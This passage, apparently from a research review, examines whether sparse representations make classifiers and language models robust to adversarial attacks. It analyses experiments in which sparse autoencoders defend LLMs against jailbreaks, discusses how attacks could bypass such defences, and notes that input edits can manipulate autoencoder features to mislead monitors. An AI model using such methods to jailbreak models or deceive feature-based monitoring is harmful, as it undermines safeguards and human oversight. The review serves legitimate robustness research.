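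Sparse PCA nevertheless did better than ordinary PCA in the experiments. Steunou and colleagues kept 100 to 200 components and trained a small network with two hidden layers on them. On MNIST, a one-step attack with ε = 0.1 reduced the PCA classifier's accuracy to below 80 percent, while the sparse PCA classifier stayed above 95 percent. At ε = 0.2, the sparse PCA classifier still reached around 70 percent, while the PCA classifier was near chance. The gap was at least as clear under PGD with 40 steps and MIM with 20. A second task, distinguishing greyscale aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, showed the same pattern at lower accuracies.

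Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for sparse PCA's advantage, since both classifiers apply a linear projection followed by the same kind of ReLU network. To check, Steunou and colleagues also ran the Square Attack, a gradient-free search that changes random square regions of the image and queries the classifier up to 5,000 times. On the aeroplane and frog images, sparse PCA kept only a slight advantage under this attack. The smaller gap could mean that gradient-based attacks overstate the benefit of sparse PCA, or only that the Square Attack was weaker against both classifiers.

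When attacks on MNIST were limited by ℓ2 size, the advantage appeared only at the larger sizes tested. The largest was 0.2, which is less than two brightness steps per pixel when spread evenly over the image. Fooling the linear digit classifiers of Guo and colleagues took an average ℓ2 change of about 2. The ℓ2 tests therefore show little about attacks of a realistic size.

### Encoders modelled on the visual system

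In a standard layer, each unit computes its output from its own weighted sum. Sparse coding adds competition between the units. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied a network in which active units inhibit others with similar weights. When its activity has settled, each unit satisfies

```
u_k = b_k − sum over other units n of  G_kn × a_n
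a_k = max(0, u_k − λ)
```

Here b_k is the match between the input and the unit's own pattern, G_kn is the overlap between the patterns of units k and n, a_n is the output of unit n, and λ is the threshold. The network minimises the same kind of objective function as the encoder of Sulam and colleagues, with outputs that can't be negative.

For example, suppose two units have patterns of length 1 with an overlap of 0.5, and λ = 0.1. If the input is exactly the first pattern, the first unit settles at 0.90 and the second stays at 0. The input then changes by a vector of length 0.3 that is perpendicular to the first pattern and leans towards the second. An ordinary unit with the first pattern as its weights would not respond, because its weighted sum stays the same. In the sparse coding network, the second unit rises to 0.28 and pushes the first down to 0.76.

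Paiton and colleagues describe this in terms of surfaces that join all inputs giving a unit the same response. These surfaces are flat for an ordinary unit but curve away from the origin for a sparse coding unit, because the unit needs a stronger input to give the same response when the input differs from its preferred pattern. They measured the curvature of 100 units in 600 planes each and found it in nearly all the planes relevant to the data. The curvature increased with the number of units per input dimension.

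An attack on a unit moves the input at right angles to such a surface. Paiton and colleagues argue that the curvature turns this direction towards patterns the network has learned, so the attacker has to make a meaningful change to the input. They also report that networks with this inhibition resisted adversarial attacks better than networks without it.

However, the inhibition does not necessarily make a unit's activation harder to change. When both units in the example are active, the most effective change of length ε shifts the first unit's activation by 1.15ε, compared with ε for an ordinary unit. To raise the first unit's activation, the attacker adds some of that unit's pattern and removes some of the other unit's pattern. The bound that Sulam and colleagues proved for the whole code also grows as patterns become more similar. Inhibition therefore changes which attacks work best, and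 might make them easier for a person to notice, but it does not lower each unit's worst-case sensitivity.

Sulam and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse the loss under attack can be on new inputs than on the training set. With d input values, p patterns and m training examples, and leaving out logarithms, the difference is at most about

```
√( (d + 1) p / m )
```

times the largest possible loss. For their digit model, with 256 patterns and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is about 1.8. The difference can never exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound gives no guarantee there. Their certificates for individual images do not depend on it.

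Kim, Rego and colleagues, in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, built a larger imitation of the visual system. A model retina turns the image into noisy spikes, which the system adds up over 128 milliseconds. A sparse coding network with the same kind of inhibition then encodes the result, and a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet50, labels the output. They tested 1,000 photographs:

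| Front end | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Model retina | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Model retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |

The retina accounts for about four fifths of the gain, and sparse coding adds 5 points. More importantly, Kim and colleagues ran the PGD attack on ResNet50 alone, without the front end. This tests whether the system removes a disturbance designed for a different target, which is closer to a noise test than to an adaptive attack. The robust sparse Fourier transform had passed the same kind of test, but its protection disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that their output is "inherently immune" to adversarial examples therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

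Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, tried much harder to break their own encoder. The encoder compares each 4 × 4-pixel patch of a CIFAR-10 image with 500 patterns learned from clean images and keeps the 50 strongest responses. It then drops each of these with 95 percent probability, leaving two or three on average. It replaces each remaining response with a fixed positive or negative value, or with zero if the response is below a threshold. A decoder turns the code back into an image-sized array, which goes to an ordinary classifier.

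The threshold is three times the most that an attacker can change a response, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the response's pattern, so an attacker can never reverse the sign of an active response. Unless the ranking of the responses changes, the attacker can switch on or off only those whose original size is between two and four times that maximum change. The stability theorems require this kind of margin, but natural images still produce many responses in the vulnerable range.

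The system was 80.06 percent accurate without an attack. A white-box attack with ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 61.28 percent, and a second attack reduced it to 39.53 percent. The first attack averaged gradients over the random dropping and used a smooth substitute for the threshold. Three adversarially trained networks scored between 42 and 46 percent, far below the first result but above the second.

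For this attack, Bakiskan and colleagues built a copy of the system with the same encoder but trained its decoder to reproduce the original image. Because the copy's output resembles its input, an attacker can treat the encoder and decoder as passing the image through unchanged, and so skip these troublesome layers when computing gradients. The resulting images also fooled the real system. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, a shorter account of the work, describes the result as slightly worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

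They also removed parts of the encoder one at a time and retrained the rest:

| Encoder | No attack | White-box attack | Attack from a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without threshold and fixed values | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without selecting the 50 strongest | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

The threshold raises accuracy by 23 points under the white-box attack but by less than two under the attack from a copy, so nearly all of its apparent benefit was gradient masking. Removing the random dropping makes the white-box attack almost useless but strengthens the attack from a copy, so a white-box score can improve while the defense gets weaker.

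Selecting the strongest responses looks more useful. Removing this step reduces the lower of the two accuracies under attack by 16 points. But it also reduces accuracy without an attack by 14 points, so the selection may mainly preserve information that the classifier needs.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories, the complete system reached 65.45 percent under the strongest attack against it at the same ε, compared with 53.32 and 59.46 percent for two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on the encoder used only 20 steps from a single start, so the system's true robust accuracy could be lower on both sets of images. Some of the protection still seems real, because the system never trained on adversarial examples and an ordinary network scored zero under attack. But the design combines random dropping, the threshold and sparse selection, so the protection cannot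 be credited to sparsity alone.

### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use these autoencoders mainly to study what a language model represents, and also to gauge superposition. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

```
z = ReLU( W_enc h + b_enc )
h' = W_dec z + b_dec
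```

The code z typically has 16 times as many entries as h, but most of them are zero. Training makes h′ as close to h as possible while penalising activity in z.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a pretrained sparse autoencoder at one middle layer of each of six language models, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters, without changing the models' weights. The later layers received the autoencoder's reconstruction h′ instead of the original activations h. The attacks tried to make each model comply with about 218 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer, so lower figures are better for the defence.

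The median success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 55 percent on the undefended models to 19 percent on the models with autoencoders. (The medians calculated from the figures for individual models are 53 and 20 percent.) The median success rate of a search-based attack that does not use gradients fell from 19 to 10 percent. The attacker optimised both attacks against the model under test.

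The second comparison is weak because the search-based attack was weak. On four of the six undefended models, it succeeded less often than the same harmful requests with no attack. Inserting the autoencoder cut the average success of those plain requests from 30.9 to 16.0 percent, so part of the effect is a general change in the model's behaviour. Earlier work found that the errors an autoencoder makes in rebuilding h can alter a model's behaviour. A less capable model might give fewer harmful answers.

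The benefit also depended on how success was judged. On a separate collection of 1,500 adversarial prompts that did not target these models individually, average success fell from 23.2 to 16.0 percent with the autoencoder when scored by one automatic judge. When scored by another, it fell from 44.8 to 41.4 percent, which was within the margin of error. Under a simple check for refusals, success was about 96 percent with or without the autoencoder.

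Saiyed and colleagues also varied the sparsity of the autoencoder in the Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters. The gradient-based attack succeeded 77.3 percent of the time on this model with no autoencoder. For the next table, the attacker optimised the attack on one version of the model and used it on the other:

| Active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
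| From undefended to defended model | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| From defended to undefended model | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

Attacks on the defended model succeeded more often as the number of active features rose. Saiyed and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger sparsity disrupts attacks, but the success of a transferred attack depends on how similar the two models are as well as how robust the target is. With more active features, an autoencoder can usually rebuild h more accurately, which makes the defended and undefended models more alike. Attacks should then transfer better in both directions, and they broadly did. Attacking the defended model directly at every level of sparsity would separate the two explanations.

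Protection also depended on which autoencoder was used and at which layer. In the LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, transferred attacks succeeded 22.5 percent of the time with one autoencoder and between 0.5 and 2.3 percent with others at the same layer. In the Gemma model, they succeeded 0.9 percent of the time with an autoencoder at layer 5 and 51.4 percent with one at layer 35. In a seventh model, Qwen2.5, an autoencoder at layer 23 gave no protection (attacks succeeded 59.6 percent of the time with it and 58.8 percent without it).

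### Did the attacks on the autoencoders run long enough?

Saiyed and colleagues say that gradient masking does not explain their results, because the attacker could compute gradients through the autoencoder. The attackers of k-WTA networks could compute gradients too. What matters is whether following them leads to the damaging inputs, and the success rates for individual models suggest that it sometimes did not:

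| Model | Undefended, direct attack | Defended, no attack | Defended, transferred attack | Defended, direct attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

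On both LLaMA models, the direct attack succeeded less often than either a transferred attack or the plain request with no attack. On Mistral, it did no better than the plain request. An attacker can always submit the plain request, so these figures understate what an attacker can achieve. Taking the most successful of the three options for each defended model gives a median success rate of 25 percent instead of about 20, which is still less than half of the undefended median. Counting a request as answered if any of the three options worked would raise the defended median further.

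The main experiments stopped the gradient-based attack after 500 steps. Saiyed and colleagues also compared 500 with 1,500 steps on 50 requests, but reported results only for attacks optimised on one model and used on another. Attacks optimised on the undefended models did no better against the defended ones after the extra steps, which is unsurprising because those steps optimised for a different model. But when attacks optimised on the defended LLaMA model were used on the undefended version, their success rate rose from 24 percent after 500 steps to 64 percent after 1,500. The search was clearly still improving after 500 steps, so the most important result to report would have been its success rate on the defended model after 1,500.

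Other measurements fit either explanation. On the smaller LLaMA model, the loss the attacker was minimizing ended 31 percent higher with the autoencoder than without it, and the average cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attack stagnated because the sparse code restricted the attacker's options. An attack could also stagnate because the gradients did not lead to damaging inputs, even if many remained.

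A decisive test would attack the defended models directly, using more steps and several starting points, including the best transferred attack, until the success rate stopped rising. Since h′ approximates h, the test should also try gradients computed as if the autoencoder returned its input unchanged, while still scoring every attempt on the real defended model. Essentially the same shortcut revealed the weakness in Bakiskan and colleagues' encoder. A gradient-free search would be a useful check if it were about as strong as the gradient-based attack on undefended models. If success under all of these attacks levelled off well below the undefended rate, gradient masking would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the results with those for a dense autoencoder of equal reconstruction error could then help show whether sparsity or the general change in behaviour was responsible.

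### Autoencoder features can be moved too

Saiyed and colleagues propose that attacks depend on a shared set of features, which the sparse code disrupts. They measured the overlap between the most active features on two inputs as the number shared divided by the number active on either. The overlap was 0.36 among adversarial inputs and 0.09 between adversarial inputs and random text. But it was 0.33 among random texts, so adversarial inputs were hardly more alike than random ones. The two kinds of input activate different features, but the comparison doesn't show that attacks are confined to an unusually small set.

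Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that small changes to the input can also manipulate the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts, as Saiyed and colleagues note. An attacker could therefore mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading those features.

The two findings are compatible, because changing a few features need not change the model's answer, and an autoencoder could make some attacks harder even if its own code is easy to disturb. But the original argument for sparse codes assumed that most active units stay the same when the input changes slightly. If an attacker can change them with small edits, any protection from the autoencoder must come from something else, such as the information it discards.

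## Studies in which sparsity goes with vulnerability

Researchers build sparse autoencoders because they think a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it works only if most features are absent from any one input. Several studies have found that networks become easier to attack as their features get sparser, or as their weight is concentrated in fewer neurons. Most of these results concern kinds of sparsity other than that of sparse codes, although they seem to contradict the idea that sparse codes are robust.

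### How packed features interfere

Suppose a layer represents each feature i as a direction v_i of length 1. The layer's activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by a_i, the strength of its feature in the current input. To read off feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h and v_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

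```
v_j · h = a_j + sum over other features i of  a_i (v_j · v_i)
```

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the rest is interference from the other features. There is no interference if all the directions are at right angles, but that is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. A ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

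Feature sparsity keeps interference small on natural inputs. For example, if 400 features have random directions in 100 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.1. When five features are fully present, their interference with an absent one is typically about 0.22, because their positive and negative contributions partly cancel. A threshold of 0.5 would usually remove this interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can learn negative biases that act as such thresholds.

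An attacker can make the contributions add up. Suppose the attacker changes each of the other 399 features by only 0.03, up where its overlap with v_j is positive and down where it is negative. The overlaps have an average size of 0.08, so the readout of feature j rises by 0.03 × 399 × 0.08, or about 0.96, almost as if the feature were fully present. Random changes of the same size would typically move the readout by 0.06. Ordinary training does little to suppress this combination because natural inputs hardly ever contain hundreds of unrelated features at a faint level.

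The attacker gains less under an ℓ2 budget. If the whole change to the feature activations has length ε, it can shift the readout by at most

```
ε × √( sum over all features i of (v_j · v_i)² )
```

This is ε when the features are at right angles and about 2.2ε in the example with four features per dimension. Both calculations assume the attacker can adjust every feature separately, but this may not be possible by changing pixels.

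### Toy networks with adjustable superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in very small networks of a type that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )
```

One study trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from 10 percent of inputs to all of them. When features are always present, the network represents about one per hidden unit and ignores the rest. When they are rare, it represents more, because two features that share a direction seldom occur together.

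The attack took a single gradient step that changed each input by 10 percent of the average input length. Vulnerability, measured by the damage to the reconstruction, rose with feature sparsity and with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis also repeated the attack by Elhage and colleagues, which targets one output feature at a time. With that attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

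The main results had one dip, which occurred where features formed antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions). Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, though they suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. One possible explanation is that raising either feature pushes its partner's readout below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

Changing the feature density also changes the inputs being attacked, so the networks differ in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they found, because sparser inputs activate fewer output units for an attacker to exploit. A more basic limitation is that the networks with little superposition are robust partly because they represent fewer features. At one feature per dimension, a network with 20 units represents only about 20 of the 100 features.

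Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition, by training a second set of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature density, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Many of the robust networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters.

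The evidence from full-sized image classifiers is indirect, because nobody can yet list all the features in such a network or change its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet18 classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But the activations of a robust network might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features are arranged.

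They also counted active autoencoder features on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 features were active on clean images, 128 under a one-step attack, and 351 under PGD. The large increase under PGD would be expected if strong attacks work by activating many features together. It could also arise because the autoencoder learned from clean images and represents unusual activations inefficiently.

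### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the most damaging change exactly. Each input consists of pieces of evidence for several classes, with most values set to zero, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions and computes a score for each class. The researchers could recalculate the correct label after any change to the input, so they did not count a change as an adversarial example if it changed the correct label.

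Let w_j be the direction from which the network reads class j, and let W be the matrix that compresses the input. The ℓ2 change that does most to raise the score of class k relative to class j is proportional to

```
Wᵀ ( w_k − w_j )
```

The best attack changes each piece of evidence according to how well its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes. For example, suppose an attack turns class 1 into class 2 in a two-dimensional layer, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies at (0.71, 0.71), the best attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every 1 that it changes the evidence for classes 1 and 2. An attack of length ε then shifts the difference between the scores for classes 1 and 2 by 2ε instead of 1.41ε. Both layers have three classes and two dimensions,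 so the larger shift comes only from how the classes are arranged.

The changes that PGD found closely matched the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. This match is partly expected, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is a mixture of the predicted directions. The Square Attack uses no gradients, yet the changes it found in the largest network still had a similarity of 0.55 to the predicted ones.

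Removing the superposition is a more informative test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Stevinson and colleagues then increased the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2:

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
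| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also increases from left to right in each row, which itself makes the task harder. But this can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy was 31.0 percent with six classes in two dimensions and 92.0 percent with five classes in five dimensions.

Superposition may also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If features tend to occur together, a network can reduce its errors by arranging them so that they interfere little. Strong correlations therefore lead networks with different random starting weights to nearly the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. A rotation leaves the dot products unchanged, so the same attack works best on both networks. Five percent of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were independent, 33 percent when they were correlated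 in pairs, and 98 percent when a correlation pattern linked all the classes.

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the arrangement of the class directions. The correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

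Widening this layer hardly made the classifiers more robust, however:

| Dimensions for ten classes | No attack | Common corruptions | PGD, ε = 2/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The corruptions include blur, noise and weather effects. The table shows a network gaining 27 percentage points in accuracy under these untargeted changes but only 2 under attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, since accuracy under corruption improves with width while accuracy under attack barely improves. The figures also show that crowding among the classes in the last layer is not the main weakness of these classifiers. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, or the attacks may exploit something else. They therefore describe superposition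 as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Weight concentrated in few neurons

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons hold most of the total weight magnitude. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can shift the input to any neuron in a layer by at most ε times the layer's operator norm, which is the largest ℓ1 norm of any neuron's weights in that layer.

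A simplified case shows how concentration raises this limit. Let F be the square root of the sum of all squared weights in the layer. If r neurons share the weight equally, and each has s non-zero weights of the same size, then

```
largest shift = ε × F × √( s / r )
```

For a layer with 100 neurons, 100 inputs and F = 10, this gives:

| Neurons that carry the weight | Non-zero weights per neuron | Largest shift |
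| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 10ε |
| 4 | 100 | 50ε |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2ε |
| 4 | 10 | 16ε |

Barsbey and colleagues prove a more general upper bound, which allows for unequal neurons and for weights that are small rather than exactly zero. They also prove a similar bound for ℓ2 attacks on layers that magnify a few input directions much more than the rest.

A larger shift is not necessarily more harmful, because the signal from the image may grow by the same factor. Barsbey and colleagues checked this in a small network for handwritten digits. They held F fixed and concentrated the layer's effect on a few input directions. Attacks lined up more closely with those directions, and the change in the hidden activations grew relative to the activations themselves. In a similar network for CIFAR-10, PGD aligned with the most sensitive direction within about six steps. A search that only queried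 the network's outputs also found sensitive directions, but took around 200 steps.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained transformers with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. One was a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, and the other was a Swin Transformer for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Penalty strength | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attacked |
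| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The attack budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, because larger attacks can push the accuracy of undefended networks close to zero and hide any difference between them. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty also lowered ordinary accuracy by 9 points, so some of the lost robustness may come from a generally worse classifier. This is less of a concern on SVHN, where robust accuracy fell by 30 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.4.

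The pattern also appeared in a ResNet18 under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain it. It persisted after adversarial training, although all the networks were then more robust. Barsbey and colleagues also looked for universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Concentrating the weight made networks more vulnerable to these. Scaling up evenly spread weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but no more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

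The codes in these networks differ from the kind Ahmad and Scheinkman proposed. Ahmad and Scheinkman's boosting rule spreads activity over all the units, while the penalty on whole neurons leaves much of a layer unused. By the counting argument, too, a code that leaves so many units unused should be less robust.

### Why moderate weight sparsity can still help

Guo and colleagues found that moderate pruning made networks with hidden layers more robust, which appears to conflict with these results. The studies differ mainly in which weights became zero. Guo and colleagues removed small individual weights and pruned each layer to a similar degree, while Barsbey and colleagues used a penalty that weakens entire neurons. In the simplified formula, removing small individual weights lowers s, which reduces the largest shift, while weakening entire neurons lowers r, which increases the shift.

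Barsbey and colleagues found that adding a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons under ℓ∞ attacks. The penalty did not help against ℓ2 attacks on layers that magnify a few directions, which is consistent with the earlier point that sparse weights lose their advantage under an ℓ2 budget.

Too much sparsity can also make a network more vulnerable. Guo and colleagues tested two heavily compressed networks for recognizing handwritten digits. Removing 99 percent of a convolutional network's weights lowered its accuracy under a one-step ℓ∞ attack from 78.9 to 67.9 percent, and reduced the average ℓ2 change needed to fool it from 2.72 to 1.74. Removing 98 percent of a fully connected network's weights raised its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 26.6 to 38.2 percent, but reduced the average ℓ2 change needed to fool it from 1.39 to 1.11.

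They found a similar rise and fall for activation sparsity, which they produced by penalising large activations during training:

| Network | Inactive units | No attack | One-step ℓ∞ attack | Average ℓ2 distance to an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| Fully connected | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
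| Convolutional | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| Convolutional | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

The percentage of inactive units refers to the last hidden layer. That layer has 100 units in the fully connected network, so at 95 percent only about five are active. A drop in robustness at this point fits the earlier count of chosen bit flips, in which it took fewer flips to confuse codes with fewer on bits. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed in either network, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the drop.

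The gains at moderate sparsity are less certain. The ℓ∞ figures come from a single-step gradient attack, and the ℓ2 distances come from DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear. In the original k-WTA tests, robustness also peaked at an intermediate level of sparsity, but a stronger attack later reduced that robustness almost to zero. ReLU networks don't have k-WTA's discontinuities, so a collapse of that size is less likely here, but these experiments need repeating with stronger attacks.

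### When pressure for robustness produces sparsity

Training that favours stability can also produce sparsity. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that only a small share of the neurons in many ordinarily trained networks are active on any one input, although the networks were not trained to be sparse. In the language model T5, skipping the inactive neurons could in theory save about 90 percent of the computation in the blocks that contain them.

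Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the effect to the way networks learn. Training in small, noisy steps tends to end at a flat minimum, where slight changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. An inactive ReLU unit helps flatten the loss because a small change to its weights or input has no effect. A network could also flatten its loss in other ways, such as shrinking its weights, but Peng and colleagues argue that normalisation layers and the tendency of weights to grow during training largely rule these out, leaving sparsity.

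The "adversarial robustness" in their title means stability under changes to the hidden features and the weights. A network can withstand these changes and still misclassify every image after a small change to the image itself. The sparsity they explain arises in ordinary training, which produces networks that are very easy to attack through their inputs.

Training against attacks on the input also seems to make a network's activations simpler. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Both received further training on the same billion tokens, but one also trained against a gradient-based attack on the vectors that represent its input tokens. This attack then raised the robust version's loss by 0.36 and the other's by 1.64.

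Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders of the same size on both versions, with an average of 32 active features per token. The reconstruction error was 1.1293 for the robust version and 1.1601 for the standard one, a small difference of 2.65 percent that was consistent across three training runs of each autoencoder. The difference was about 12 percent after rescaling the activations, so smaller activations alone don't explain it. On a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, the robust version activated 1,196 autoencoder features and the standard one activated 1,612.

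As with the ResNet18 classifiers, a lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean less superposition. Elimadi found that stronger adversarial training concentrated the variation in the activations along fewer directions, which alone would make them easier to reconstruct. The effect of adversarial training on the number of features is also unsettled. Elimadi cites a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues in which it sometimes expanded a model's set of features.

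Even if adversarial training reliably produced sparser representations, imposing sparsity would not necessarily make a network robust. Adversarial training selects features that survive attacks, while a rule that keeps the largest activations selects features only by the size of their activations.

### Narrow layers and wide codes

Superposition and wide sparse codes rely on sparsity for different reasons. In superposition, features are rare, so a narrow layer can represent many of them along overlapping directions. A wide sparse code represents each pattern with a small set of its thousands of units, so unrelated patterns hardly overlap. The same formulas apply to both if we treat each pattern as a feature direction of length 1.

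The next table is an illustration, not a published result. It shows how far an attacker can shift the readout of one feature out of 100, if every feature activation is open to change:

| Layer | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 dimensions, random directions | 2.4ε | 19ε |
| 2,048 units, 40 on for each feature | 1.04ε | 2.9ε |
| 2,048 units, all in use for each feature | 1.02ε | 2.7ε |
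| 100 dimensions, directions at right angles | ε | ε |

The narrow layer gives the attacker far more leverage than either wide one. The two wide layers barely differ, so the protection comes from the number of units per feature, not from sparsity. A wide layer also loses its advantage when it holds too many features. With 100,000 features in 2,048 units, the ℓ2 figures rise to about 9ε for the sparse code and 7ε for the dense one.

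However, wider layers require more computation, and networks use superposition because it lets a small layer do some of what a much larger one could. Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, making networks robust will unavoidably reduce this capacity. Larger networks may have the same problem, because they also tend to represent more features. Stevinson and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models.

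Adding a wide code after a narrow layer does not undo the interference either. A sparse autoencoder used as a defence receives only that layer's activations, so if an attacker has already pushed them in the direction of an absent feature, the autoencoder may encode that feature as present. To prevent interference, every layer that carries the features would need enough dimensions to keep them separate, starting with the encoder that first computes them from the input.
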